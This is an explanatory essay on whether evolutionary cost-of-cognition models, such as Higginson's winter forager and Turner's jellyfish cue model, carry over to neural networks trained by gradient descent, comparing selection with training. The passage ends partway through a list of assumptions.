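# Do evolutionary models of the cost of cognition apply to AI trained by gradient descent?

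## Thinking costs, rules of thumb and gradient training: the basic ideas

Animals often decide by simple rules, even when a fuller calculation would serve them slightly better. Evolutionary biologists explain this with cost-of-cognition models, in which a way of deciding spreads through a population only if it adds more fitness (survival and offspring) than building and running it takes away. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also contain some mixture of narrow rules and general procedures, produced by a training method called gradient descent. Whether the biologists' reasoning extends to these networks depends on what, if anything, corresponds to each quantity in their models.

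### Two ways to forage

The harder a small bird forages in winter, the more food it finds and the more it exposes itself to predators. The right effort therefore depends on how plentiful food is at the moment, which the bird cannot observe directly. One bird goes by how full it feels, with a set level of effort for each level of its energy reserves. Another estimates the probability that food is currently plentiful and revises it after every success or failure using Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. If an hour's search succeeds with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, and the bird starts from even odds, one success raises its estimate to 70% and a second to about 84%. A failure after that brings it back to 70%. A full calculation would also allow for the chance that conditions changed between searches.

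Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, modelled both kinds of forager and found that the one relying on its reserves survives almost as well as the other in most conditions. Its reserves work as a memory because they build up while food is abundant and run down while it is scarce. Good and bad spells tend to last, so the recent past is a fair guide to the present.

The bird that goes by fullness uses a **heuristic**, or rule of thumb. A heuristic is a fixed mapping from a few cues to an action that takes little computation and doesn't compare alternatives at run time, when the decision is made. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) give many more examples from biology in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*. One is a proposed rule for bumblebees, which remember only the last few flowers they visited. Under this rule, a bee leaves a flower cluster after finding two empty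 flowers.

The bird that tracks probabilities performs **run-time optimization**, which means it works out an action when it needs one, by comparing candidates or updating beliefs. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* describes the standard Bayesian form, in which the decision-maker updates its beliefs and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. **Search** is run-time optimization that evaluates many candidates, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of possible lines of play.

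*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The Bayesian bird would probably not meet that definition, because Higginson and colleagues calculated the best foraging effort for every combination of reserves and belief beforehand, and the bird only has to update its belief and act on it. That updating still happens at run time, and the other bird does nothing equivalent.

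### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

An observer who only watches the two birds may be unable to tell which is which. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but optimizes nothing, because its designer did the optimizing. Natural selection can similarly optimize a foraging rule over earlier generations, so that an animal following it acts as though it had calculated.

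Sometimes a rule of thumb matches the optimal policy exactly. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer cite a result showing that when prey are scattered at random across patches, a forager does best to spend the same time in every patch, whatever it finds there. An animal could follow this policy perfectly using only a timer. Two rules that psychologists study closely are tallying (count the cues in favour of each option) and take-the-best (go by the most reliable cue that separates the options). Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that both are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely strong prior assumptions.

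Suboptimal choices are also weak evidence of a heuristic, because a Bayesian reasoner with noisy or approximate computations makes them too, as *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out.

Experimenters can do better by varying the candidate inputs separately. Higginson and colleagues suggest manipulating ghrelin and leptin, hormones that help regulate feeding, independently of how much food the animal has found. A forager that follows its reserves should respond to the hormones, while one that relies on memory should respond to its history of finding food. Such experiments are easier in neural networks because researchers can record and alter every number inside the system, though the numbers are harder to interpret.

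### The inequality behind the evolutionary models

The models differ in their details but share a skeleton. Write *B* for the fitness benefit of a way of deciding and *C* for its fitness cost. Run-time optimization spreads at the expense of a rule of thumb only if

*B*(optimization) − *B*(rule) > *C*(optimization) − *C*(rule).

In a hypothetical example, Bayesian birds would survive the winter 61% of the time and reserve-following birds 60%, ignoring the burden of the machinery each needs to make decisions. The Bayesian birds keep their advantage only if their machinery reduces survival by less than one percentage point more than the rule's machinery does. Otherwise, selection favors the rule, even though it gives worse decisions.

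The costs and benefits of thinking have to be expressed in the same unit, which for an animal is fitness. Energy that a bird uses for nervous tissue can't be stored as the fat it needs to survive a cold night, and this affects its fitness whether or not a biologist can calculate the effect. Higginson and colleagues say that nobody can yet quantify the cost of mental mechanisms, so they assume the costs. In one comparison, they set the cost of Bayesian learning at twice that of the reserve rule. Such models are therefore better at showing where sophisticated thinking would bring a large benefit than at predicting which mechanism a particular species will have.

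Cost is irrelevant when the rule decides at least as well as the optimizer. The left-hand side of the inequality is then zero or negative, so the rule is favored even when the two cost the same.

### Four kinds of cost

"Cost" covers several things that need not rise and fall together.

| Kind of cost | What it pays for | Example in an animal | Example in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cost | Having the machinery at all | Growing and maintaining brain tissue | Parameters and the hardware to hold them |
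| Running cost | Using the machinery for one decision | Time and energy spent weighing several cues | Computation, including text generated before an answer |
| Acquisition cost | Getting a strategy to work in the first place | Generations of selection on a foraging rule | Training steps and data |
| Description cost | Specifying the strategy | Information in the genome | Information in the network's parameters |

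*Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) treats time, energy and physical machinery as separate resources in both natural and artificial systems, and shows that using less of one can require using more of another. For example, a system that stores the results of earlier computations can decide faster, but it needs more memory. In the table's terms, it lowers its running cost by raising its capacity cost.

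Acquisition cost is the easiest to overlook, because the strategy has usually been acquired by the time anyone studies it. A rule that takes little computation to use can still have taken a lot to acquire. The bird that follows its reserves seems to need little computation, but its response to hunger works only because selection has fitted it to how often food supplies change and by how much.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate description cost with a maze. Listing every turn on the route through one long maze takes a lot of information. A general procedure for finding a way through any maze takes fairly little, but its running cost is higher because it needs more computation each time. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that pressure for short descriptions favours systems that optimize internally, while pressure for fast running favours precomputed heuristics. A single figure for "the cost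 of thinking" would hide these opposite effects.

### Training a neural network

A **neural network** is a program that turns an input, expressed as numbers, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its **parameters**, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Large networks have billions of them, and programmers don't set them by hand.

Developers instead choose a **loss**, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and let an algorithm reduce it. The usual algorithm is **gradient descent**. It works out, for every parameter at once, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it most steeply:

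new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss.

The gradient is the list of those sensitivities, one for each parameter. Training consists of a very large number of these updates, each called a training step.

A **forward pass** is one run of the network from input to output. Most current language models are **transformers**, networks made of stacked layers in which each position in a text can use information from other positions. They process text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a sentence, a transformer typically generates one token in a forward pass, adds it to the input and runs again. For a given input length, a standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic in each pass, however hard the question is.

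Training usually has more than one stage. In **pretraining**, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In **reinforcement learning**, the system produces an answer or takes a series of actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes significant recent gains from "reasoning systems", which use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before a final answer. These systems think more by generating more tokens, and each extra token adds to the running cost.

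Gradient descent responds only to what the loss or the reward contains. The loss for next-token prediction does not include the electricity that a forward pass consumes, so this consumption does not directly affect how training changes the parameters. Natural selection, by contrast, does act on the energy an animal uses.

Researchers dispute whether gradient descent is more like learning or genetic evolution. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, distinguishes thinking, which happens within a single decision, from learning, which happens across decisions, and from genetic evolution, which changes populations over many generations. Training adjusts one system through experience, as learning does, but it also builds the system's abilities from scratch, as evolution does.

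### When a prediction carries over

Brains and neural networks both consist of many connected units, change with experience, and use energy. To conclude from this that a network must also economize on thought would be an argument by analogy, which takes known similarities as support for a further one. The conclusions of such arguments do not follow with certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, and the support can be weak. John Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that bare analogy has long been recognized to permit too many inferences. Hubinger and colleagues, who compare training with evolution, warn that they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny.

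Causal structure is a better basis for the analogy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes the philosopher Mary Hesse's view that in a fruitful scientific analogy, the parts of the two domains correspond, and causal relations connect the parts within each domain. In cost-of-cognition models, the causal relation is the inequality. A prediction carries over to a trained network if the same inequality holds with machine quantities in it, so the extra cost of optimizing must count against the network in the measure that training responds to. Training must also be able to reach the winning strategy through small improvements, a condition that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability.

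The substitution works, for example, in reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A thousand extra tokens of reasoning then subtract 0.1, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. This is the bird's problem with reward in place of fitness. Without the penalty, the running-cost term drops out of the inequality. The trained system may still rely on rules of thumb, but the running cost of the alternatives can no longer be the direct reason.

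So a prediction can come true in networks for the biologists' reason or for a different one. The same ambiguity exists in the study of animals and people. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer think simple heuristics are common, but they consider the idea that brains might be unable to manage harder calculations the weakest reason for favouring simple rules. They put more weight on accuracy. A rule with few adjustable parts is less prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a small sample, so it may predict new cases better than a complex method.

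Both explanations predict the same behavior today, but they differ on what would change it. If a rule survives because calculation takes too much effort, reducing that effort should displace the rule. If it survives because data are scarce, making calculation easier has no effect, but more data might displace it.

Explanations specific to machines can go out of date in the same way. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected many networks of the time to be collections of highly tuned heuristics, because developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, which made it advantageous to do most of the optimizing during training. That argument depends on how developers divide computation between training and use, not on metabolic cost, and reasoning systems have since moved some of that computation to when the model answers.

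## How the evolutionary models weigh the cost of thinking against its benefit

Biologists put numbers on the inequality between benefit and cost by modelling a simple environment and comparing how well different ways of making decisions perform in it. One such model, the winter forager of Higginson and colleagues, compares strategies that selection has already perfected. A more recent model of jellyfish tests whether a crude early way of using information could become established.

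### A winter of 2,000 decisions

Higginson and colleagues divide a bird's winter into 2,000 steps of about an hour each. In every step the bird chooses a foraging intensity *f* between 0 (stay hidden) and 1 (forage at full intensity). Its chance of finding a food item is 0.7 × *f* in good conditions and 0.3 × *f* in bad ones. Conditions switch with probability 0.01 per step, so a good or bad spell lasts 100 steps on average. Each item contains 5 or 6 units of energy. The bird burns 1 unit per step, can store at most 100, and starves if its reserves reach zero.

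Predators are the other danger. Higginson and colleagues set the probability that one kills the bird in a given step at

*μ* = *f*² × 0.002 × (½ + *r*/100),

where *r* is the bird's current reserves. The last term is there because a fat bird manoeuvres badly, but the square on *f* matters more. To replace the energy it burns, the bird must forage at an intensity of about 0.26 in good conditions and 0.61 in bad ones. With the same reserves, breaking even in bad conditions is therefore about 5.4 times as dangerous as breaking even in good ones. The bird does best to feed when food is easy to find, which requires some idea of when that is.

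A bird that always knew the conditions would forage harder in bad times than in good if it had fewer than 30 units in reserve, because it would be close to starvation. Above 30 units, it would forage less in bad times, living off its fat until food became plentiful again.

Higginson and colleagues compared five kinds of forager. For each one, they worked out the best policy possible with the information that forager has. They used dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every state by taking its future consequences into account.

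| Forager | How it judges conditions | Assumed cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Knows them | Left out of the cost comparison, on the assumption that it cannot evolve |
| Bayesian | Estimates them from its record of finding food | 2*ψ* |
| Reserve-based | Infers them from its own reserves | *ψ* |
| Fixed bias | Always assumes the same probability of good conditions | None |
| Pessimist | Always assumes food is scarce | None |

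All five foragers adjust their foraging to their reserves, since any animal must eat when it is close to starving. Only the reserve-based forager also treats its reserves as evidence about the world. The fixed-bias forager never updates its guess about conditions, and the guess that serves it best is always more pessimistic than the truth, because eating too little in bad conditions does more harm than eating too much in good ones.

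Before the cost of cognition is included, perfect knowledge improves survival by much less than 5% over either the Bayesian or the reserve-based forager in most conditions. Survival differs between the Bayesian and reserve-based foragers by less than 1% in most of the environments studied, and by 0.04%, or a few birds in every 10,000, in the baseline environment described above. The results barely changed when the food came in larger but rarer items.

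The gap is small because knowing the conditions is most valuable when spells are long, and long spells also give fat reserves time to rise or fall, so the reserves reflect past conditions well. When spells are very short, the Bayesian forager cannot learn fast enough to benefit much.

### Where Bayesian learning earns its keep

In environments between those extremes, the bird's reserves lag behind changes in the food supply. If spells last around 20 steps and food differs greatly between good and bad times, a bird can enter a bad spell with reserves that still reflect the good one, and it may die before it adjusts. The Bayesian forager has a clear advantage here. Higginson and colleagues found that it remains the best choice even at double the cost of the reserve rule. At the lower of the two cost levels tested, it was also best where changes in the food supply were subtle and infrequent.

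The reserve-based forager does best where good and bad times are about equally common and do not alternate too quickly. If food is nearly always plentiful or nearly always scarce, the fixed bias is enough, because an animal can behave as though conditions never change. Higginson and colleagues conclude that some animals should be insensitive to real changes in their food supply. An experimenter who saw no response might blame a limited brain when the species gains nothing from responding.

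The conclusion that fast, strong fluctuations favour learning contradicts earlier work by David Stephens and others, who expected learning to do best at intermediate rates of change. Higginson and colleagues point out that the earlier models did not include a simple alternative to learning, such as the reserve rule. Whether a sophisticated strategy does best in a model depends on which simple ones the model includes.

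The costs are the weakest part of the model. Higginson and colleagues tried values of 0.001 and 0.004 for *ψ*, which they call a survival cost per time step, and described both the values and the factor of two as arbitrary. The exact position of each boundary between winning strategies is therefore arbitrary too. The direction in which the boundaries move is more informative. As the cost of Bayesian learning rises relative to that of the reserve rule, Bayesian learning wins in a gradually narrower range of environments.

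The forager makes one decision per step, so the cost per step could also represent either the upkeep of the machinery (capacity cost) or the effort of using it (running cost). That cost may be too high for the reserve rule. Even the fixed-bias forager has to sense its reserves to avoid starving, so Higginson and colleagues doubt that using the same signal as a memory adds much cost.

The analysis leaves out the cost of acquiring a policy and does not address how a population of animals would arrive at one, because dynamic programming gives each forager its best policy from the start. Higginson and colleagues could not prove that their method had found the best possible reserve-based policy, but a better one would only bring the rule closer to Bayesian performance.

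### When a first attempt at using information can spread

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), take up that problem with a simpler animal, a jellyfish that may or may not respond to touch as a sign of a predator. A jellyfish that ignores touch can still protect itself by swimming briskly all the time, but this wastes energy whenever no predator is near. They ask when a mutant that uses the cue can invade a population of these constant swimmers.

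Turner and colleagues define cognition broadly, as acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information. The cue user in their model follows a rule of thumb, comparing one signal with one threshold, and does no optimization when it decides. This model covers a more basic step than the one from relying on fullness to Bayesian updating, but it weighs costs against benefits in the same way.

A predator is present with probability *p*. The strength of the touch signal varies randomly along a bell curve, which is centred on 0 when there is no predator and on *y* when there is one. The jellyfish flees if the signal exceeds its threshold. There are four possible outcomes, each with a payoff in lifetime fitness:

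- *v*ₕ for fleeing from a real predator
- *v*ₘ for failing to flee from one
- *v*꜀ for staying put when it is safe
- *v*f for fleeing needlessly

A jellyfish that always flees receives *v*ₕ when a predator is present and *v*f when one is absent. The cue user does better than this only when it correctly stays put, and worse only when it misses a predator. It also pays *ky* for its sensor, where *k* is the metabolic cost per unit of *y*. It can therefore invade if

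(*v*꜀ − *v*f)(1 − *p*) × P(stays put when safe) − (*v*ₕ − *v*ₘ)*p* × P(misses a predator) > *ky*.

Dividing everything by (*v*ₕ − *v*ₘ)*p*, the stakes of missing predators, leaves a condition with only four quantities:

*γ*Φ(*x* + *y*/2) − Φ(*x* − *y*/2) > *κy*.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. The first Φ is the chance of correctly staying put and the second is the chance of missing a predator. The other symbols have these meanings:

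- ***y*, discrimination:** how far a predator shifts the average signal, measured in standard deviations. A larger *y* means a better sensor.
- ***x*, bias:** how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two bell curves. With a negative *x* the jellyfish flees on weak evidence, and with a positive *x* it waits for strong evidence.
- ***γ*, complexity:** the stakes of fleeing needlessly divided by the stakes of missing predators, or (*v*꜀ − *v*f)(1 − *p*) / (*v*ₕ − *v*ₘ)*p*. It lies between 0 and 1 because Turner and colleagues assume that always fleeing beats never fleeing. Near 1, both errors matter about equally. Near 0, avoiding predators is almost all that matters, and Turner and colleagues call such an environment regular.
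- ***κ*, metabolic cost:** *k* divided by the stakes of missing predators.

The jellyfish pays for its sensor whatever it decides, so *κ* is purely a capacity cost. Using the sensor once more costs nothing extra.

### What remains when thinking is free

In one environment that Turner and colleagues plot, a predator is present a quarter of the time. The payoffs are 40 for escaping it, 0 for missing it, 7 for staying put in safety and 0.33 for fleeing needlessly. The stakes of fleeing needlessly are (7 − 0.33) × 0.75, or about 5, and those of missing predators are 40 × 0.25, or 10, so *γ* is 0.5. The table shows how three mutants would fare in this environment.

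| Bias *x* | Discrimination *y* | Stays put when safe | Misses a predator | Left side | Invades if *κ* = 0? | Invades if *κ* = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 23% | 11% | 0.008 | Yes | No (cost 0.025) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | −0.10 | No | No |
| 0 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.26 | Yes | Yes (cost 0.10) |

The two mutants with *y* = 0.5 have the same poor sensor. The jumpy one, with a bias of −1, gains just enough to invade if the sensor uses no energy, but a small energy demand is enough to stop it. The unbiased one can't invade even if the sensor uses no energy, because it misses four predators in ten and the energy it saves by staying put doesn't make up for that.

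Setting *κ* to zero removes the metabolic cost of cognition but not the losses from errors, so cognition can still do worse than no cognition. Likewise, in any learning system that isn't penalized for computation, a half-working procedure can do worse than a crude response that ignores its input.

With a predator present a quarter of the time, the unbiased mutant chooses wrongly in 40% of cases and the jumpy mutant in about 61%, almost always by fleeing when there is no predator. Selection still favors the jumpy mutant because its errors do less harm. Turner and colleagues conclude that a suitable bias can compensate for a bad sensor, so the first organisms to use information may not have needed reliable senses.

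For a given sensor, the best bias in the model is ln(*γ*)/*y*, which is about −1.4 here. Even this raises the left side only to 0.013, about half of the sensor's cost at *κ* = 0.05. If the cost is above 0.013, the jellyfish needs a better sensor or a different environment. If *γ* rises to 0.95, so that needless flight is nearly as serious as a missed predator, the left side for the unbiased mutant rises from −0.10 to about 0.17, and it succeeds easily with the same poor sensor. Complex environments make the transition easier because many combinations of bias and sensor work in them, while in regular environments the transition can't happen until a mutation supplies a suitable pair.

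### Why improvement stops

Once cue users have taken over, selection improves their sensor as long as the benefit of fewer errors exceeds the added metabolic cost. In Turner and colleagues' equations, with *γ* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.1, this improvement stops at a discrimination of about 2.8. The jellyfish still misses about 5% of predators and flees about 12% of the time when it is safe. Halving the metabolic cost raises the stopping point to 3.7 and reduces those errors to about 2% and 5%.

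Without a metabolic cost, selection in the model would go on refining the sensor indefinitely, because each improvement brings a smaller gain than the one before but the gain never falls to zero. Metabolic cost therefore makes it harder for cognition to start and limits how elaborate it becomes. Removing the cost removes that limit entirely, but it makes starting only somewhat easier, because errors remain an obstacle.

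Turner and colleagues also explain why an animal with excellent senses may seem to ignore them. Deadlier predators make errors more harmful overall, which favours a better sensor. They also make missing a predator much worse than a false alarm, which favours fleeing on slight evidence. African savanna herbivores have keen senses, yet the more vulnerable species are quicker to prepare to flee. An observer who saw only how often they fled might think they had poor eyesight and followed a crude rule.

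The model covers only one task, omits learning, and treats bias and discrimination as inherited traits that selection can adjust separately. Real nervous systems reuse the same parts for many tasks, so the value of an eye or a brain circuit is the sum of what it contributes to all of them.

### The case that thinking can be cheaper

Both models assign a larger penalty to more sophisticated decision-making. The philosopher Armin Schulz argues that it is sometimes less of a burden than simpler decision-making. He contrasts reflexes, which link perceptions directly to actions, with representational decision-making, in which an animal first forms an internal state that stands for something in the world ("a predator is near") and acts on that. In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a summary of his book *Efficient Cognition* (2018), he accepts that representations slow decisions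 down and demand more attention, but argues that reflexes become a burden in another way because an animal needs so many of them.

His main example is an ape deciding whether to join a coalition. An offer might come as a hand gesture or a movement of the eyes, from five high-ranking apes or seven lower-ranking ones. A purely reflexive ape needs a separate reflex for each combination of signal and coalition. If there are 4 ways to make an offer and 10 kinds of coalition worth joining, it needs 40 reflexes. An ape with representations needs only 15 links. Four lead to "this is an offer", ten lead to "this coalition is attractive", and one leads from the two representations together to joining. If joining stops being a good idea, the reflexive ape has to change all 40 links, while the ape with representations has to change only the last one.

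Representations need fewer links than reflexes only when there are enough kinds of offer and coalition, because the number of links grows with the product of those kinds for reflexes but with their sum for representations. With 2 kinds of offer and 2 kinds of coalition, the reflexive ape needs 4 links and the representing ape 5. Schulz therefore expects representations to be advantageous where the right action depends on many different perceptions, the animal can work out that action fairly easily, and the environment changes relatively often.

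An ape that groups perceptions in this way still maps each recognized situation to a fixed action, so it is not yet optimizing at run time. Schulz thinks an animal that represents its goals can go further and compute its response without the table. Optimizing would then cost less than using the rules, which makes the cost difference in the inequality negative. Optimization could therefore spread even if it led to the same decisions as the rules, and Schulz does argue that its advantage is doing the same things more efficiently.

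A reviewer of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes how the book accounts for the cost of cognition. Schulz describes an organism with 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider", which representations could reduce to 8. The reviewer objects that a reflexive organism just reacts, without considering its dispositions. Its reflexes use metabolic energy, but Schulz offers no common measure for comparing that energy with the effort of manipulating representations. A brain that uses less energy doesn't automatically help an animal either. If the animal uses the saved energy to grow a larger body, for example, it benefits only where there is enough food to support one.

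The reviewer allows that Schulz may still be right when the number of reflexes is large enough. The objection weakens his claims about effort more than his counting, because an organism that never consults its 40 links still has to grow them, and something has to specify them. His argument is therefore most convincing for capacity and description costs, which he reduces by accepting a higher running cost.

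Representation also has alternatives other than a huge table of reflexes. The reviewer describes a female cricket that finds a chirping mate without an internal map. Her sense organs are placed so that the direction of the sound creates a difference that can steer her. As with the winter bird's fat, an observer might credit the brain with something the body does.

Schulz, in *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, extends the argument from reflexes to rules of thumb. Researchers disagree about whether organisms rely on many specialized decision rules, as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others think, or on a few general ones, such as maximizing expected utility. Schulz sees this as a larger-scale version of the contrast between reflexes and representations, so the same conditions should determine which kind of rule an organism uses. A general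 rule becomes worthwhile once the specialized rules it would replace are numerous or need frequent revision.

Populations can also mix ways of making decisions. *The Simplicity Paradox* (Lazebnik, 2026) compares a society in which everyone processes information thoroughly with one in which most members use simple heuristics and a specialized centre makes the complex decisions. The second society can do better if the effort it saves outweighs what its members lose by delegating imperfectly. The paper is about people and institutions, but it gives a reason not to assume that selection must settle on one way of making every decision.

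### When the environment no longer matches the rule

Selection fits a strategy to the environments in which it evolved. Higginson and colleagues tested what happens when a strategy no longer fits its environment by placing foragers adapted to one rate of change in worlds where good and bad spells were much longer or much shorter.

The forager with perfect knowledge of current conditions generally did worse than the Bayesian and reserve-based ones, because its policy relied on a wrong expectation about how long those conditions would last. The other two were partly protected because experience kept changing the estimates or reserves that guided them. The Bayesian forager did best when conditions changed faster than the foragers' policies assumed. When conditions changed more slowly, simpler strategies such as the reserve rule did best, because reserves are a reliable guide when good and bad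 spells are long. If spells were far longer than expected, even the pessimist could do best.

In a University of Exeter (2018) news release, Higginson suggested that animals that use body condition as a cue might cope with climate change better than expected. The experiment supports this only for changes in the timing of good and bad conditions. Food was as easy to find as before within both good and bad conditions, so fullness was still a useful guide to food supply. A change that made fullness a poor guide would be a harder test of the reserve rule.

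In Turner and colleagues' model, the effect of an environmental change depends on how far cognition has already evolved. In one example, predators become deadlier and *γ* falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Jellyfish whose sensors are still poor now make too many fatal mistakes, so constant swimmers replace them and cognition is lost. Jellyfish with good enough sensors survive and evolve better ones, because the combined cost of the two kinds of error is now higher. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how good the sensors already were, as well as the costs and benefits in the new environment.

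### Five predictions to test

These models and arguments suggest five predictions about when more general ways of deciding replace simple rules. Each can be tested on trained networks as well as on animals.

1. **Costlier thinking means simpler rules.** If the price of run-time optimization rises in the measure that does the selecting, and nothing else changes, rules of thumb should replace it in more environments.

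2. **More varied tasks favour general procedures.** A stock of specialized rules grows with the number of situations it has to cover. Beyond some number, a procedure that works out the answer should need less machinery or a shorter description.

3. **Change between lifetimes, with reliable cues, favours learning.** An inherited response is often wrong if each generation meets different conditions. Learning should pay if those conditions last long enough within a life, and leave clear enough signs, for the animal to discover and use them.

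4. **Selection stops at good-enough rules.** Improvement should end when the next gain in accuracy is worth less than it costs, even if a better procedure exists.

5. **Rules fail when conditions change.** A rule that selection has fitted to one environment should do badly in another, while a procedure that uses current information should hold up better. The winter foragers already suggest a narrower version, in which the outcome depends on whether the change makes the rule's cue less reliable.

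## What plays the part of natural selection, and how a gradient update differs from it

In all five predictions, natural selection determines whether simple rules or more general procedures evolve. Networks don't reproduce, so something else has to play this role. The three candidates are training itself, the decisions of the people who design the training, and competition among finished models.

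| Selection corresponds to | The genome corresponds to | A lifetime corresponds to | Cost models that would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The network's parameters | An **episode**, one bounded stretch of interaction such as a game or a conversation | The winter forager and the jellyfish, if the loss or reward includes the costs |
| Developers' choices | The code, including the reward and the architecture (the layout of the network) | The whole training run | Models of how large or flexible a learner is worth building |
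| Competition among finished models | Whatever developers copy from one model to the next | A model's period of use | The same inequality, with usefulness and price in place of fitness |

Under the first mapping, suppose developers train a network to play the winter bird. Each simulated winter is an episode, the parameters encode the foraging policy, and training adjusts that policy between winters. At the end of each winter, the network loses any estimate it has formed of the food supply. The developers have to decide whether to subtract a penalty for updating beliefs, but everything else in the forager model has a counterpart here.

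Under the second mapping, the network's rules of thumb are more like habits an animal learns during its life. The cost models then apply to the learner instead of its habits. For instance, the point at which selection stops improving the jellyfish's sensor corresponds to the point at which developers stop enlarging a network because the next gain in accuracy isn't worth the price of the hardware.

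Competition among finished models can penalize a model that costs too much to run. But these models differ in many ways at once, so their success or failure is a poor test of any single rule inside them.

All three processes can operate together. The dispute is over which one best explains what a trained network does.

### Is training more like evolution or like a lifetime?

Steven Byrnes argues for the second mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He compares the human genome to the code programmers write to train and run a game-playing program. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained program. Engineers, who design things on purpose, take the place of evolution.

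Byrnes supports this with the history of engineering. People who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied how animals fly instead of breeding generations of machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run but rest on a few simple principles.

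The argument is mainly about who will design AGI, and a network can learn rules of thumb in training even if people designed the learning algorithm. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, "sorta" learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, though he doubts that this is enough for AGI. Reasoning systems now work through long problems without changing their parameters, so training can produce procedures that work things out at run time, whether or not Byrnes would consider them enough for AGI.

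The better mapping also depends on the animal. Much of what a human adult knows comes from learning, so selection has shaped human thought largely by shaping how people learn. In the models, the winter bird and the jellyfish inherit their policies, and selection acts on them directly. Gradient descent is similarly direct, since it changes the parameters that produce the behaviour. The first mapping is therefore reasonable for these two models, even if it is a bad guide to human evolution.

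Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against expecting AI abilities to jump suddenly just because human abilities did. Pope estimates that a brain making two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Death then erases what each brain learned, apart from what culture passes on. Developers don't train AI systems by running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the learner.

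Some researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. Pope mentions a method whose inner process used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later work removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

This is a good reason to reject predictions that depend on the two-level structure, but most cost-of-cognition models don't. The jellyfish learns nothing during its life, yet the balance of benefits and costs still determines whether it uses the touch signal. Pope's objection matters more for the third prediction, about learning within a lifetime, because an episode of a few thousand tokens offers far fewer chances than a human life to use what was learned and so offset the cost of learning it.

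### The Lande equation and the gradient step

Biologists use the Lande equation to predict how a trait responds to selection over one generation:

change in mean trait = heritable variance × selection gradient, or Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*.

*G* is the part of the variation between individuals that offspring reliably inherit. *β* is the slope of fitness with respect to the trait (strictly, of the logarithm of mean fitness). The gradient step introduced earlier looks much the same when written as a change:

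change in parameter = −step size × gradient of the loss, or Δ*θ* = −*η*∇*L*.

Both equations multiply a slope by a factor that sets how far to move. Developers choose that factor in gradient descent, whereas in evolution it depends on the population's existing variation. If every bird inherits the same memory capacity, *G* is zero and memory won't improve in the next generation, however useful a better one would be.

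With several traits, *G* becomes a table that also records which traits vary together. Suppose selection favours better memory (*β* = 1) and opposes higher energy use by the brain (*β* = −0.5). Each trait has a heritable variance of 0.010, and their covariance is 0.008 because many of the same genes affect both.

- Memory changes by 0.010 × 1 + 0.008 × (−0.5) = +0.006.
- Energy use changes by 0.008 × 1 + 0.010 × (−0.5) = +0.003.

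The brain ends up using more energy despite selection against it. If memory and energy use were two separate parameters, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.010 would raise memory by 0.010 and lower energy use by 0.005. But real networks don't have one parameter per trait, so a change that improves one behaviour can still alter another that shares its parameters.

### When selection follows the gradient

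Under strong assumptions, natural selection and gradient descent share more than similar equations. In a simple model, a parent produces slightly mutated offspring, and a fitter mutant is more likely to replace it. A tiny mutation changes fitness only to the extent that it points up or down the fitness slope. Uphill mutations therefore succeed more often than equal mutations in the opposite direction, while sideways movements cancel out on average, so the average step points along the gradient.

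Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed mathematically that training a neural network by random mutation and selection becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise as the mutations become very small. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, found something similar for an algorithm that produces several mutants and keeps the best candidate. This algorithm follows a version of gradient descent with a cap on the size of each step and noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

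To carry the simple argument over to natural selection, one has to assume that:

- the fitness of each genome stays fixed, whatever other individuals do
- the genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers
- mutations are equally likely in every direction
- mutations are vanishingly small
- each mutation either takes over or dies out before the next one appears
- lineages don't exchange genes

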